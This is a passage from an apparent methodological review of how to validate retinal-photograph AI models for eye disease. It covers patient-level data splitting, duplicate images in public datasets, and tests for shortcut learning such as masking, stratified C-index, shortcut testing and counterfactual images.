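In progression studies, repeat visits can also put photographs of the same patient in both the training and test sets. Suppose a clinic photographed a patient in 2015, 2017 and 2019, and she developed wet AMD in 2020. If the 2015 and 2019 photographs are in the training set with the label "progresses" and the 2017 photograph is in the test set, a model can classify the 2017 photograph correctly just by recognising her eye. *A Disease-specific Retinal Aging Biomarker for Predicting Progression* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) avoided this overlap in its forecasts of late AMD. It divided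 the 2,740 AREDS participants into 2,192 for development and 548 for testing, and kept both eyes and every visit of each participant in the same group.

A patient's other eye can leak information too. According to the survey *Multimodal Deep Learning for Diabetic Retinopathy*, the public datasets ODIR-5K and EyePACS have 10,000 photographs of 5,000 patients and about 88,000 photographs of 44,000 patients, respectively. If a developer randomly assigns 80% of such photographs to training, there is an 80% chance for each test photograph that the photograph of the patient's other eye is in the training set. ODIR-5K's disease labels describe the patient rather than each eye, so copying them to both photographs also gives both the same label. *From Canon to Nikon* notes that the original benchmark for its Brazilian dataset did not split the images by patient.

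The remedy is to assign patients, rather than images, to the training and test sets. A stricter option is to keep only one image per patient from each source, as *Deep Learning and Glaucoma Specialists* (2018) did for a glaucoma referral model. This also removes the correlation between a patient's two eyes, but it discards much of the data and cannot work for models that use images from a series of visits.

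### Leakage through processing and modelling

Developers often augment their data by adding flipped, rotated or recoloured copies of each image. Splitting by patient doesn't prevent leakage if they do this before the split. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* describes an early version of a dataset in which the researchers had augmented the images before splitting them. As a result, 64.6% of the test patients also had altered copies of their images in the training set. The researchers then rebuilt the split by patient and augmented only the training images.

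Tampu and colleagues list two other ways test data can leak into a model's development. Developers may choose a network's settings by its test score, or standardise the images using averages computed over the whole dataset, including the test images. Developers should choose the settings and compute the averages using the training data alone.

Leakage can also arise between two stages of a model. Dong and colleagues trained five networks, each on four-fifths of the development participants, and averaged their outputs to produce a retinal measure for each eye. They then fitted a survival regression to these averages. Four of the five networks had trained on any given development participant's images, so the measure probably looked more informative than it would be for a new person. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have made the regression too optimistic. The regression may therefore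 give the measure too much weight, but the test results are not contaminated, because none of the networks had trained on the test participants. Fitting the regression to the output of the one network that had not trained on each participant would have avoided the problem.

Leakage also occurs when an input records the outcome. The review *Unmasking biases and navigating pitfalls in the ophthalmic artificial intelligence lifecycle* cites a model that predicted sepsis from an antibiotic prescription, which doctors write because they already suspect sepsis. For models that predict progression, the best protection is to check that every image and clinical value predates the forecast and that the outcome comes after it.

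Tampu and colleagues also tried to detect leakage automatically by training networks on random labels and looking for test scores above chance. The result was only suggestive for Kermany's version 2 (p = 0.071), and the method found no clear sign of leakage in the other datasets, although some of their training and test sets also overlapped. One likely weakness is that they scored the networks against the true labels, which memorising random labels would not help a network predict. A more direct test would give each patient one random label before the split and score the network against those same labels, so that any consistent success would have to come from recognising patients.

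### Duplicate photographs in public datasets

Many public datasets have no patient identifiers, so nobody can verify a patient-level split. The best available substitute is to search for duplicate images. Sourav, Miti and Mony (2026), in *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation*, searched a collection of 5,318 photographs from two eye hospitals in Faridpur, Bangladesh. They computed MD5 hashes (short codes that are the same for identical data) for each file and for its cropped pixels. They found 464 groups of identical photographs, 942 images in all, filed under more than one diagnosis. In 167 groups, the same photograph was labelled both glaucoma and healthy, so at least 167 of those labels must be wrong.

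Duplicates with the same label inflate a test score, but duplicates with conflicting labels can lower it because the memorised answer is then wrong. Sourav and colleagues removed every conflicting group because they could not tell which label was right. This removed 35.8% of the myopia images but only 3.9% of the DR images. The conflicts were concentrated in diagnoses that are hard to tell apart, so the cleaned test set may be easier to classify than images from a clinic's patients.

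Earlier studies of the Faridpur photographs reported accuracies from 0.77 to 0.96. The study that reported 0.96 expanded the 5,318 photographs to 21,272 images, four versions of each, before splitting them. If a random fifth of these images go into the test set, more than 99% of the test images have another version of the same photograph in the training set. The studies used different image sets and methods, so their accuracies cannot be compared directly, but their ranking may depend as much on how they split the data as on their models.

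Duplicate images can also appear when someone redistributes a dataset. Sourav and colleagues found that the versions of two glaucoma datasets on Kaggle, a data-sharing site, contained each photograph twice under different names. Removing the copies reduced one dataset from 2,040 images to 1,019 and the other from 1,300 to 650.

A few duplicates may do little harm. *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading* (Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues, 2026) used a ready-made split of APTOS 2019, a public dataset for DR grading, in which 33 of the 366 test images had duplicates in the training or validation data. Removing the duplicates lowered the model's agreement with the graders only from 0.873 to 0.866, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and larger grading errors count more heavily.

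Test accuracy is inflated more when a larger share of the test images duplicate training images. Suppose a model is right on 80% of new images and on every image it has seen. If 9% of the test images are duplicates, as in APTOS, its accuracy rises to about 82%. If 92% are duplicates, it rises to about 98%. The small increase in APTOS does not rule out leakage from images of the same patients' other eyes, because a search for duplicates would not find those images and the dataset has no patient identifiers.

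A hash of the file misses any resized or recompressed copy. To find such copies, Boumeshed and colleagues reduced each image to a 96 × 96 grey thumbnail, subtracted a blurred version to remove broad differences in brightness, and counted two images as duplicates if the remaining patterns correlated at 0.98 or more. They also searched for mirrored copies.

The matching threshold and image preparation need testing, because all fundus photographs look somewhat alike. *Comparative Evaluation* first compared 64 × 64 thumbnails at a threshold of 0.95 and got tens of thousands of matches, some of them between healthy and diseased eyes, because the bright disc on a dark background in every photograph dominated the comparison. Masking the background, raising the resolution and using a stricter threshold fixed most of this problem. In a test, the new method found all 40 exact copies and all 40 recompressed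 copies, with no false matches among 4,000 unrelated pairs. But the rebuilt dataset's 5,911 images form about 17.5 million pairs, and zero errors in 4,000 trials is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.075%, or some 13,000 false matches. Someone should therefore inspect the flagged pairs before deleting any images.

The search for overlap should also cover any dataset intended for external testing. *MyoSpectrumNet*, a study of severe short-sightedness, used several public datasets that lacked patient identifiers. The researchers thought substantial overlap unlikely because the datasets came from different sources, but they could not rule it out and did not describe their results as fully independent validation. Test images can also overlap with a foundation model's pretraining data. Sourav and colleagues note that RETFound's pretraining images may include some of their external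 test photographs, but they did not check for this. The effect may be small because pretraining uses no disease labels, but a validator cannot rule out overlap without seeing the list of pretraining images.

### How much information two eyes provide

Even without leakage, a second eye from the same patient adds less information to a test than a new patient's eye would, and the loss is easy to calculate for an average. If a measure has variance σ² and correlates at *r* between the two eyes, the variance of the mean over *n* people with two eyes each is:

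σ²(1 + *r*) / 2*n*

The mean of *m* independent eyes has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of eyes:

*m* = 2*n* / (1 + *r*)

Dong and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.72 between the two eyes for their retinal measure. At that correlation, 2,000 eyes from 1,000 people give about as much information about the mean as 2,000/1.72, or about 1,160, independent eyes. The correct margin of error is √1.72 ≈ 1.31 times as wide as one that treats all the eyes as independent.

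Further images of the same person add even less information. If a person has *k* images and every pair has the same correlation *r*, the set is equivalent to *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent images. Seventeen photographs correlated at 0.72 would be equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

The figure of 0.72 is specific to one measure in one study and does not apply to AUC or the C-index. For those, researchers usually resample patients instead of eyes. A bootstrap draws patients at random with replacement, includes both eyes of each patient drawn, recalculates the score, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results gives the confidence interval. Sourav and colleagues did this with 210 patients in one of their glaucoma test sets.

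### How an attribute becomes tied to the label

A dataset with no leakage can still contain shortcuts. Patients photographed at different clinics or with different cameras may differ in their risk of disease, as in the earlier specialist clinic example. Pooling several collections can create a much stronger link between image source and disease. If the healthy photographs come from one source and the diseased ones from another, every difference between the sources in camera, cropping, compression and population also separates the labels. *Deep Learning and Glaucoma Specialists* pooled development images from DR screening, an AMD study, Indian eye hospitals and the UK Biobank. Glaucoma is unlikely to be equally common in all of these, so a validator would want to know its frequency in each.

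Image quality can correlate with disease because both are related to age. Older people tend to have smaller pupils and cloudier lenses, which make photographs darker and less sharp, and they are also more likely to develop late AMD. A model could therefore associate blur with progression. Developers can also create such a link if they discard poor images more strictly from one group than from another.

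Treatment can leave marks in retinal photographs that a model may use as shortcuts. Laser treatment for advanced DR scars the retina, so a model trained to detect severe disease may learn to find the scars and then miss severe disease in untreated eyes, which most need attention. In a progression model, scars could be associated with either higher or lower risk, because a treated eye has had severe disease but may now be stable. If the endpoint is first treatment, scars in a baseline photograph mean that the patient has already reached it. An artificial lens fitted in cataract surgery leaves a subtler mark by changing the colour of the photograph.

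The frequency of follow-up affects the label. Suppose two patients both progress in month 7, but one has appointments every three months and the other once a year. Their records show progression at months 9 and 12 respectively, so with a ten-month horizon, only the first counts as progressing. Clinicians see high-risk patients more often, so anything in the image that indicates a busy specialist clinic may predict recorded progression better than actual progression. Some AMD models take a patient's whole series of photographs as input, and they could also use the number and spacing of visits.

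Optic disc size can influence how a grader labels glaucoma. The disc has a pale hollow at its centre called the cup, which enlarges as glaucoma destroys nerve fibres, but large healthy discs also tend to have large cups. A grader who relies on the cup-to-disc ratio will label too many large discs as glaucoma, and a model trained on those labels will learn the same mistake.

Age, sex and race can be associated with disease in the general population or only in the sample. Dong and colleagues found that each additional year of age was associated with a 7% higher rate of progression to late AMD, after adjustment for smoking and retinal signs of AMD. In *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning*, Betzler, Yang and colleagues (2021) cite evidence that postmenopausal women are more prone to AMD, and that men are more prone to DR and open-angle glaucoma. Race can become linked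 to the outcome through access to care, for example if one hospital serves a community whose members are usually diagnosed late.

### What networks can read from the retina

Betzler and colleagues tested how well networks could identify a person's sex from fundus photographs, using 172,170 images of 9,956 adults in Singapore. All the images came from the same model of camera, so differences between cameras cannot explain the results. They split the data by person and trained separate networks for photographs centred on the optic disc, on the macula and on more peripheral areas.

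The AUC was 0.87 for a single image and 0.94 for a person, whose examination typically included about ten images. Accuracy depended on the part of the retina and on age:

| Photographs tested | AUC, under 65 | AUC, 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on the optic disc | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Peripheral | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| All fields | 0.89 | 0.82 |

For disc-centred photographs, the AUC was 0.91 in Malay and Chinese participants and 0.88 in Indian participants. The information is therefore spread across the retina but strongest around the disc. A glaucoma model could easily use it, because glaucoma detection depends on the disc.

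Cropping or simplifying an image may not remove information that a model could use as a shortcut. Coyner, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Biomarker-Based Artificial Intelligence with Risk of Racial Bias*, studied 4,095 photographs of 245 newborns whose parents had reported their race as Black or White. Doctors had screened the babies for retinopathy of prematurity, a disease of the retinal blood vessels in babies born early. The researchers first trained networks to identify race from the colour photographs. They then used another network to turn each photograph into a greyscale map of the major vessels, which removed the retina's colour, and trained new networks to identify race from the maps.

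The researchers measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged cases that are correct. A perfect score is again 1, but random guessing scores the share of cases that are positive instead of 0.5. Networks scored 0.999 on colour photographs and 0.938 on vessel maps. Combining each infant's images raised the vessel-map score to 0.995. Networks could still identify race after the researchers converted the maps to pure black and white or thinned every vessel to the same width.

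These results do not show which features the networks used. The arrangement of the vessels may differ between racial groups, or the tracing network may miss more of the faint vessels in some retinas because of their pigmentation. Either would leave a pattern in the map. The sample of 245 infants is small, and the result may not apply to adults. Still, developers cannot assume that a vessel map contains no information about race.

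Dong and colleagues forecast late AMD with a survival model based on smoking, signs of disease in the retina and the patient's actual age. Its C-index was 0.836. When they replaced actual age with a network's estimate of it from the photograph, the C-index was 0.818. It rose to 0.888 only after they also trained the network to assign higher values to eyes with more severe AMD. Estimating age from the photograph therefore gave no advantage over using actual age, and the improvement came from information about the disease. The severity score alone reached 0.873, so the combined model was only slightly better than current severity, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

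### Tabulating attributes against the outcome

The first check on shortcuts is a table of each attribute against the outcome. For progression, it should show how many patients at each clinic or on each camera progressed, remained stable or left the study, since departures can differ between clinics too. Cramér's V summarises the strength of the association in one number:

*V* = √(χ² / (*n*(*k* − 1)))

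Here *n* is the number of records, *k* is the smaller of the number of rows and the number of columns, and χ² is the sum of (observed − expected)²/expected over all cells. The expected counts are those that would occur if the attribute and outcome were unrelated. V is 0 for no association and 1 for a perfect one.

A low V can be misleading when the outcome is rare. The earlier invented rule based only on the camera has an AUC of 0.75 however many patients progress, but V falls as progression becomes rarer:

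| Share of patients who progress | Cramér's V | AUC of the camera rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| 1% | 0.11 | 0.75 |

The same caution applies to other uncommon features. In *From Canon to Nikon*, images from the Nikon camera were more than twice as likely to be inadequate, yet V was only 0.142. A validator should report the percentages and the AUC alongside V.

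Published papers often lack the information for such a table. *Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Reporting in Ophthalmology* (Chen, Geevarghese and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 27 AI models that had reached prospective testing. Developers had reported the age and sex of the training patients for only seven, and race or ethnicity for two. A validator will usually have to ask the developer for the records.

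### Predicting the outcome without the retina

Several weak associations can combine into a strong one that separate tables may miss. The next check is to fit a model to metadata alone, such as camera, clinic, year, image size, file type and quality grade. It should use the same patient split, outcome and measure of accuracy as the planned image model. Age and sex belong in a second version because, unlike file type, they may be legitimate predictors. A C-index near 0.5 for the first version is reassuring. If it reaches 0.70, an image model with a C-index of 0.80 could be relying mostly on the retina or very little on it.

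*Comparative Evaluation* provides an extreme case from disease detection. The researchers pooled 11,223 photographs from three public datasets, removed duplicates, split the data by patient, and evened out differences in illumination. Their best network classified images into seven categories with 95.53% accuracy. They then checked where the images came from and found that the width of the image file alone separated diabetic retinopathy from the other categories with 99.98% accuracy. Source and label were almost perfectly associated (Cramér's V = 0.9996).

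The networks did not receive the original image width, because the images were resized to standard dimensions. But resizing can leave traces of the width in sharpness and cropping, and the sources probably differed in other visible ways. All five networks had also detected every case of DR, which is implausible for a disease whose early signs are small and easy to miss. The researchers withdrew their conclusion about which network was best. They assembled a new dataset from a single source, with a separate label for each eye, and trained nine networks on it without naming a best one. The average AUC across categories was 0.930 internally and 0.978 externally.

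They also devised checks to run before training. One requires the labels for the two eyes to differ in at least 5% of patients, because identical labels throughout would suggest that someone had copied each patient's diagnosis to both eyes. Another requires all the images to have the same stored width. On the new dataset they applied the width check only to the first 400 of 5,911 images, but they recommend checking all of them, which takes little effort.

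A further check shrinks each photograph to 64 × 64 pixels and calculates 22 simple values, such as average colour, brightness and the proportion of the frame that isn't black. A standard classifier then makes predictions from these values alone. A cataract or a large haemorrhage can change the average colour, so the researchers' description of the values as "anatomy-free" is too strong. A high score is therefore a reason to inspect the images more closely, but it does not prove that there is a shortcut.

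### Predicting the attribute from the image

The remaining check is to train a network to predict the attribute from the image, as Betzler did for sex and Coyner for race. A validator can do the same for camera, clinic, image quality or number of visits. The data must again be split by patient, or the network may recognise people whose sex or clinic it memorised during training.

Disease can confound this check. If camera A is in a specialist clinic, a network may identify the camera from signs of severe disease in the eye. The validator should therefore train and test on eyes of similar severity, or on healthy eyes only, as Müller and colleagues did in their study of camera type. A poor result doesn't prove that the images contain no information about the attribute, because a larger network, or one trained on more images, might detect it.

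A good result shows only that the attribute is available. Sex is readable from a fundus photograph, but if men and women in the training data progress equally often and show the same signs beforehand, using it would not lower a progression model's loss. A model can even represent an attribute internally without using it. Suppose a network's embedding contains one number for the extent of drusen and another for the camera, and the final score is:

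score = 3 × drusen + 0 × camera

A second network could identify the camera perfectly from the embedding, even though changing the camera number would never change the score. If training had set the weight on the camera number to 2 instead of 0, the camera would be just as easy to identify, but it would affect every score.

The tables help identify which attributes need further tests. The main concern is an attribute that is both readable and associated with the outcome, especially if the metadata model does well with it. An attribute can also provide a shortcut without being associated with the outcome across the whole dataset. For example, a camera can be linked to more progression among patients under 70 and less among older patients, so that the two links cancel out overall. A network that also detects age could use both links, and tests on the trained model are needed to find out whether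 it does.

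## Testing whether a trained model relies on a shortcut

A model could use an attribute as a shortcut if the attribute is readable from the image and associated with the outcome, but it may ignore it. To test whether the model uses the attribute, a validator changes one thing, such as the pixels the model receives or the patients it ranks, and measures how the results change. Researchers have mostly tried these tests on models that detect disease, and have tried some of the tests only on chest X-rays, mammograms or skin images, so applying them to progression models is largely extrapolation.

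### Hiding part of the image

A masking test blacks out the region where doctors look for the disease and measures the model's AUC on the rest of the image. If the AUC stays well above 0.5, the model has another source of information, which may be a shortcut.

Masking part of the test images only, known as occlusion, tests the finished model. However, the model wasn't trained on images with black patches, so its AUC may fall simply because the masked images are unfamiliar. Researchers can instead mask the training images as well and train a new network on them. This shows what information the rest of the image contains, but not whether the original model used it.

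Masking is a useful test for glaucoma models because the main signs of the disease are at the optic disc. In *Deep learning on fundus images detects glaucoma beyond the optic disc*, Hemelings, Elen and colleagues (2021) studied 13,551 photographs of 3,592 patients at a glaucoma clinic in Leuven, Belgium. All the photographs came from one camera model, so the networks could not use the make of camera as a shortcut. The researchers covered the disc with a black circle, enlarged the circle in steps to 60% of the image's width, and trained new networks at each size. The AUC fell from 0.94 on full photographs to 0.88 when the circle reached 30% of the width, enough to cover an average disc, and barely changed as the circle grew further. When they instead tested the network trained on full photographs on masked images, its AUC was at most 0.03 lower than that of the retrained networks. It had therefore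 also learned to use the retina outside the disc.

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, ran a similar test on Chákṣu, a public dataset of 1,345 photographs from three cameras. They trained separate networks on full photographs, on the disc alone and on everything except the disc. They made the disc-only and disc-free images in two versions, one cut along the disc's outline and the other along a rectangle around it.

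| | Leuven | Chákṣu |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, full photograph | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| AUC, disc hidden | 0.88 | 0.58 (outline), 0.44 (rectangle) |
| AUC, disc kept and the rest hidden | 0.93 (disc and a wide surround) | 0.78 (outline), 0.64 (rectangle) |

Hiding the disc brought the AUC on Chákṣu close to chance, as expected if the networks relied on the disc. This doesn't contradict the Leuven result. Hemelings and colleagues had ten times as many photographs and retrained every layer of their network, while Sourget and colleagues kept most of theirs frozen. The Sourget network had an AUC of only 0.68 even on full photographs, so it could easily have missed faint signs elsewhere in the retina.

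Such signs may well exist. Glaucoma destroys nerve fibres that run across the retina to the disc, and Hemelings and colleagues think their network most likely detected subtle changes in how this layer of fibres reflects light. They did not test that explanation directly, and age is another possible explanation. In their data, the share of photographs showing glaucoma rose from zero in patients under 20 to 82% in those aged 80 or over. Ranking the photographs only by the five reported age bands would give an AUC of about 0.78.

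Hemelings and colleagues suggest that the network made only limited use of age, because its performance was higher than the correlation of 0.56 between age and glaucoma. But an AUC and a correlation are on different scales, so 0.78 is the fairer figure to compare with 0.88. Age could explain much of the result, though probably not all of it.

An external test can provide evidence against only some shortcuts. On REFUGE, a public set of 1,200 photographs from two camera models, the AUC was 0.87 with full photographs and 0.80 with the largest circle. A model that relied on a quirk of the Leuven clinic would be unlikely to perform this well on REFUGE, but one that relied on a link between age and glaucoma could, because that link exists in most populations.

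Further tests would help to determine whether the masked model relies on nerve-fibre damage or age. One is to recalculate its AUC among patients of nearly the same age. If the AUC drops towards 0.5, most of the model's performance came from age. Another is to compare the model's scores with the thickness of the nerve-fibre layer, which OCT can measure in the same eyes. If the model detects real damage, eyes with thinner layers should score higher than other eyes of the same age, and hiding the bands of retina where the layer is thickest should lower the AUC more than hiding an equal area elsewhere.

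A mask can itself reveal the label. Cutting along the disc's outline leaves a patch that shows the disc's size, and a large disc is not a sign of glaucoma. Sourget and colleagues tested this by enlarging the masks for only one class of patients. The AUC of the disc-only network rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement and stayed there. Its scores therefore depended strongly on how much of the image was visible, and some of its original AUC of 0.78 probably came from disc size. The AUC of 0.64 with a rectangular mask, which hides the outline, is consistent with this. The enlargement also exposed a thin ring of retina in only one class, so the network may have used the ring as well. Hemelings and colleagues reduced the problem by using a circle of the same size for every eye.

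Sourget and colleagues also tested their networks on 18,000 photographs from another glaucoma dataset, AIROGS. The network trained on full photographs had an AUC of 0.65, and the disc-only network had an AUC of 0.53. They used unmasked photographs for every network, so the disc-only network was tested on a kind of image that was not in its training data. Its poor result is therefore weak evidence about whether what it learned from the disc would transfer.

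A specialist can help interpret a masking result by reading the same masked images. In the chest X-ray part of Sourget and colleagues' study, networks detected pneumonia with an AUC of 0.74 even when rectangles hid the lungs. A radiology resident found only 2 of the 35 conditions present in images with the lungs hidden, which suggests that the networks used something other than recognised signs. This check is less informative for glaucoma, because a network might detect real damage that a specialist cannot see. Hemelings and colleagues cite evidence that doctors can see defects in the nerve-fibre layer in a photograph only after about half the layer has gone.

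How well masking would work on a progression model depends on the disease. For AMD, a validator could hide the macula, but the lesions of DR can appear almost anywhere in the retina, so no single mask would remove them all. In both diseases, masking also misses any shortcut that lies within the relevant region or spreads over the whole image, such as a colour tint from the camera.

### Comparing patients within the same camera, grade and age band

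A model that relies on which camera took the image can have a higher AUC on patients from both cameras combined than on patients from either camera alone. Suppose that camera A photographed 80% of the patients whose disease progressed and 20% of those whose disease did not, and that camera B photographed the rest. Within each camera, the model ranks patients with an AUC of 0.70, but it also adds the same large amount to every score from camera A. The table takes every pair of one patient who progressed and one who did not, and groups the pairs by which camera photographed each patient.

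| Progressor's camera | Non-progressor's camera | Share of all pairs | Ranked correctly | Contribution to pooled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the other patient's | Same as the other patient's | 32% | 70% | 0.224 |
| A | B | 64% | 96.5% | 0.618 |
| B | A | 4% | 22% | 0.009 |

The pooled AUC is 0.85, but the model's AUC would be only 0.70 at a clinic with a single camera. In most pairs of a progressor and a non-progressor, the progressor was imaged with camera A and the non-progressor with camera B. The extra amount the model adds to camera A scores makes those pairs easy to rank.

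In stratified testing, the validator calculates the AUC separately for each camera. A pooled AUC well above the per-camera AUCs suggests a shortcut but doesn't prove one. If camera A is in a specialist clinic, its patients have more severe disease, and a model that correctly reads severity will also have a higher AUC on the pooled data. The validator should therefore compare the scores of patients who had the same baseline grade, age and outcome but different cameras. If the scores from camera A are still higher, the model is probably responding to the camera.

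A model can have the same AUC on two cameras but perform very differently on them at a given threshold. For example, if invented scores follow bell curves of equal width, one threshold can give 90% sensitivity and 30% specificity on camera A, but 29% sensitivity and 90% specificity on camera B, even though the AUC is 0.70 on both. Sensitivity and specificity at the intended threshold therefore belong in the same table as the AUC.

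In *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023) trained a breast cancer detector on mammograms from the United States and the United Kingdom. Its AUC was 0.838 on the American test set, 0.892 on the British one and 0.945 on the two combined. Cancer was present in 0.9% of the American screening examinations and 31.4% of the British ones, because cancer cases were deliberately overrepresented in the British collection. The model gave British images higher scores whether or not they showed cancer.

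Tsue and colleagues also split the combined test set into two artificial halves, one with the British cancers and the American healthy examinations, the other with the American cancers and the British healthy examinations. Giving British images higher scores raises the AUC in the first half and lowers it in the second. The AUC differed by 0.367 between the halves. In the invented example, the corresponding AUCs are 0.965 and 0.22. This comparison can reveal a shortcut that the pooled AUC misses. In a later version of their model, Tsue and colleagues found that pooling images from two types of scanner no longer inflated the AUC, but the model still gave higher scores to images from one of them.

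For a progression model, the most important groups are baseline grade and age band, because a clinic knows both already. The C-index of 0.826 for DeepDR Plus among people with no retinopathy holds grade constant but lets age vary. Holding both constant produces small groups. With three grades, four age bands and two cameras, there are 24 groups, and 120 progressors would leave an average of five in each. A separate C-index for each group would be too uncertain to use. The validator can instead compare only patients in the same group and add up the pairs:

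Stratified *C* = Σ (correctly ranked pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / Σ comparable pairs

Both sums are over the groups. If the ordinary C-index is 0.85 and the stratified one is 0.60, most of the model's ranking ability comes from grade, age and camera, and the model adds little to what the clinic already knows.

The test works only for recorded attributes. If age bands are wide, age can still influence the ranking within a band, since a 70-year-old and a 79-year-old may share one. The test also does not detect a shortcut that operates inside every group, such as image blur, unless the validator stratifies by that too.

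### Varying the attribute information in a network

Stratified results may show that a model performs worse for older patients, but not why. The model may be using age as a shortcut, or the disease may simply be harder to see in older people. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, devised a procedure to distinguish these explanations. They tried it on chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions, but not on retinal images.

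One definition of a shortcut is designed to work for attributes such as age, which can have a real link to disease. Under this definition, a model's use of an attribute is a shortcut if it makes performance less equal between groups without considerably improving overall performance. To test for this, researchers train many versions of a model that contain different amounts of information about age, then check whether the performance gap between groups changes with that amount.

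Each version has a shared network that turns the image into an embedding, and two small outputs that predict the disease and the patient's age. During training, the researchers multiply the adjustments that come from the age output by a chosen factor. A positive factor pushes the shared network to store more information about age, a negative factor pushes it to discard that information, and zero gives the ordinary model. Brown and colleagues trained five networks with each of 25 factors, giving 125 models per dataset.

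They then measured two things in each model, starting with how much age information it held. They froze the shared network and trained a simple predictor of age on its embeddings. For one of their chest X-ray datasets, a network trained only to estimate age had an average error of 6.4 years, while always guessing the mean age gave an average error of 13.6 years. An error near 6.4 therefore means the embedding contains a lot of information about age, and an error near 13.6 means it contains almost none.

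To measure the performance gap, they fitted two logistic regressions with age as the only predictor. One estimated the chance that the model flags a patient who has the disease, and the other the chance that it flags a patient who does not. If *b*₁ and *b*₀ are the slopes per year of age, the gap is:

Separation = (|*b*₁| + |*b*₀|) / 2

A value of 0 means that neither rate rises or falls steadily with age. At 0.02, the odds of being flagged change by a factor of e^(0.02 × 10), or about 1.22, for each decade of age.

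The final step is to calculate the rank correlation, across the models, between the error in estimating age and the separation. A significant negative correlation counts as evidence of a shortcut, because it means models with more age information have larger separation. Brown and colleagues left out models whose AUC for the disease was below 0.8. The table shows their results for acne and for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), where they changed the age gap in the data by removing selected patients.

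| Training data | Difference in mean age, with and without the condition | Rank correlation | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, age gap widened | 11.2 years | −0.668 | < 0.001 |
| Effusion, age gap removed | about 0 | 0.116 | 0.22 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.177 | 0.075 |

The effusion results match the method's predictions, and they also show that finding an attribute in an embedding is not enough to establish that the model relies on it. Brown and colleagues compared models from two of the effusion datasets with age errors in the same range, 8.5 to 9.5 years. The average separation was 0.0016 with the age gap removed and 0.0384 (equivalent to a 47% change in the odds per decade) with the gap widened. The models held similar amounts of age information but differed greatly in how their performance varied with age.

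The acne result is less clear than Brown and colleagues suggest. They found no sign that a shortcut caused the model's large performance gap, because the correlation (−0.177) was not significant. But it is close to the −0.224 that they took as evidence of a shortcut in the original effusion data, and with about a hundred models in each case, the difference could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that any shortcut based on age explains little of the gap for acne.

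This procedure requires the training data and the means to train dozens of networks, so an outside validator who receives only a finished model cannot use it. It also tests a way of building models, of which the finished model is only one example. Brown and colleagues warn that the result is unreliable unless the factors change the amount of age information over a wide range and every group is large enough to measure performance well. The separation measure can also fail to detect poor performance in both the youngest and the oldest patients, because the two trends can cancel out.

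Applying the test to progression would require replacing the yes-or-no label with progression by a fixed time and accounting for patients who left before then. Holding baseline grade constant would also be sensible, because older patients often have more advanced disease, so removing information about age might also remove information about severity.

### Changing one attribute of the image

A counterfactual image shows the same eye with one thing different, for instance as another camera would have photographed it. A validator can give both versions to a finished model and compare the scores. The average effect of the camera is:

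Effect = average of [score(eye as seen by camera A) − score(same eye as seen by camera B)]

Suppose a progression model predicts an average risk of 19% for the camera A versions and 12% for the camera B versions. If only the camera has changed, the seven-point difference is an error caused by the camera. Pairs of real photographs of the same eyes, taken with both cameras, would be better evidence, but clinics rarely have them.

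Müller and colleagues made this kind of change to fundus photographs with their image-generating model. The model represents the camera, a patient attribute (age or ethnicity) and everything else about the eye in separate groups of features. Swapping one group between two patients produces, for example, an image of the first patient's eye with the second patient's age.

To check the age exchange, they trained a classifier to sort the model's images into three age groups. It correctly classified 70% of ordinary reconstructions. After an exchange, its answers matched the new age in 66% of cases and the original age in only 40%, close to the 37% expected by chance. The exchange had therefore moved most of the age information that the classifier could detect. However, they trained the classifier on images from the same generative models, so it may have learned age-related features that the models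 introduced. A classifier trained on real photographs would be a stronger check.

Exchanging the camera sometimes also altered the optic disc or the blood vessels, and exchanging ethnicity sometimes altered the vessels as well as the pigmentation. If a glaucoma model's score changed after a camera exchange, the altered disc could be the reason. Müller and colleagues trained their image-generating model only on healthy eyes, at a resolution of 256 × 256 pixels, and it reproduced thin vessels inaccurately. It would therefore need further development before anyone could use it to audit a model that looks for small lesions. An audit should also compare an exchanged image with a reconstruction of the same eye with nothing exchanged, because comparing it with the original photograph would mix the effect of the exchange with the loss of fine detail.

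In a second kind of counterfactual, the generator changes an image as little as possible until the classifier gives a different answer, and the validator looks at what has changed. It is reassuring if a DR classifier switches to "diseased" when haemorrhages appear, but if it switches when a clinic's logo appears, it has learned a shortcut.

Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, edited retinal photographs with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images by removing the noise in small steps. They added noise to a real photograph and then removed it. At each step, a diabetic retinopathy classifier steered the image towards a chosen diagnosis, and a penalty kept it close to the original. The method added features that looked like small haemorrhages and fatty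 deposits to images of healthy eyes, and removed such features from images of diseased eyes.

Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers tried to pick the generated photograph from sets of three and were right 36% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Five ophthalmologists also graded real and generated photographs for referable DR, and were correct on 81% of the real ones and 78% of the generated ones. Ilanchezian and colleagues had chosen the generated photographs for this second test from those that most participants had taken for real, so the result may not hold for typical generated photographs. Ophthalmologists recognised the generated OCT scans more often than chance, partly because the method removed fluid from images of diseased retinas without restoring the normal retinal thickness.

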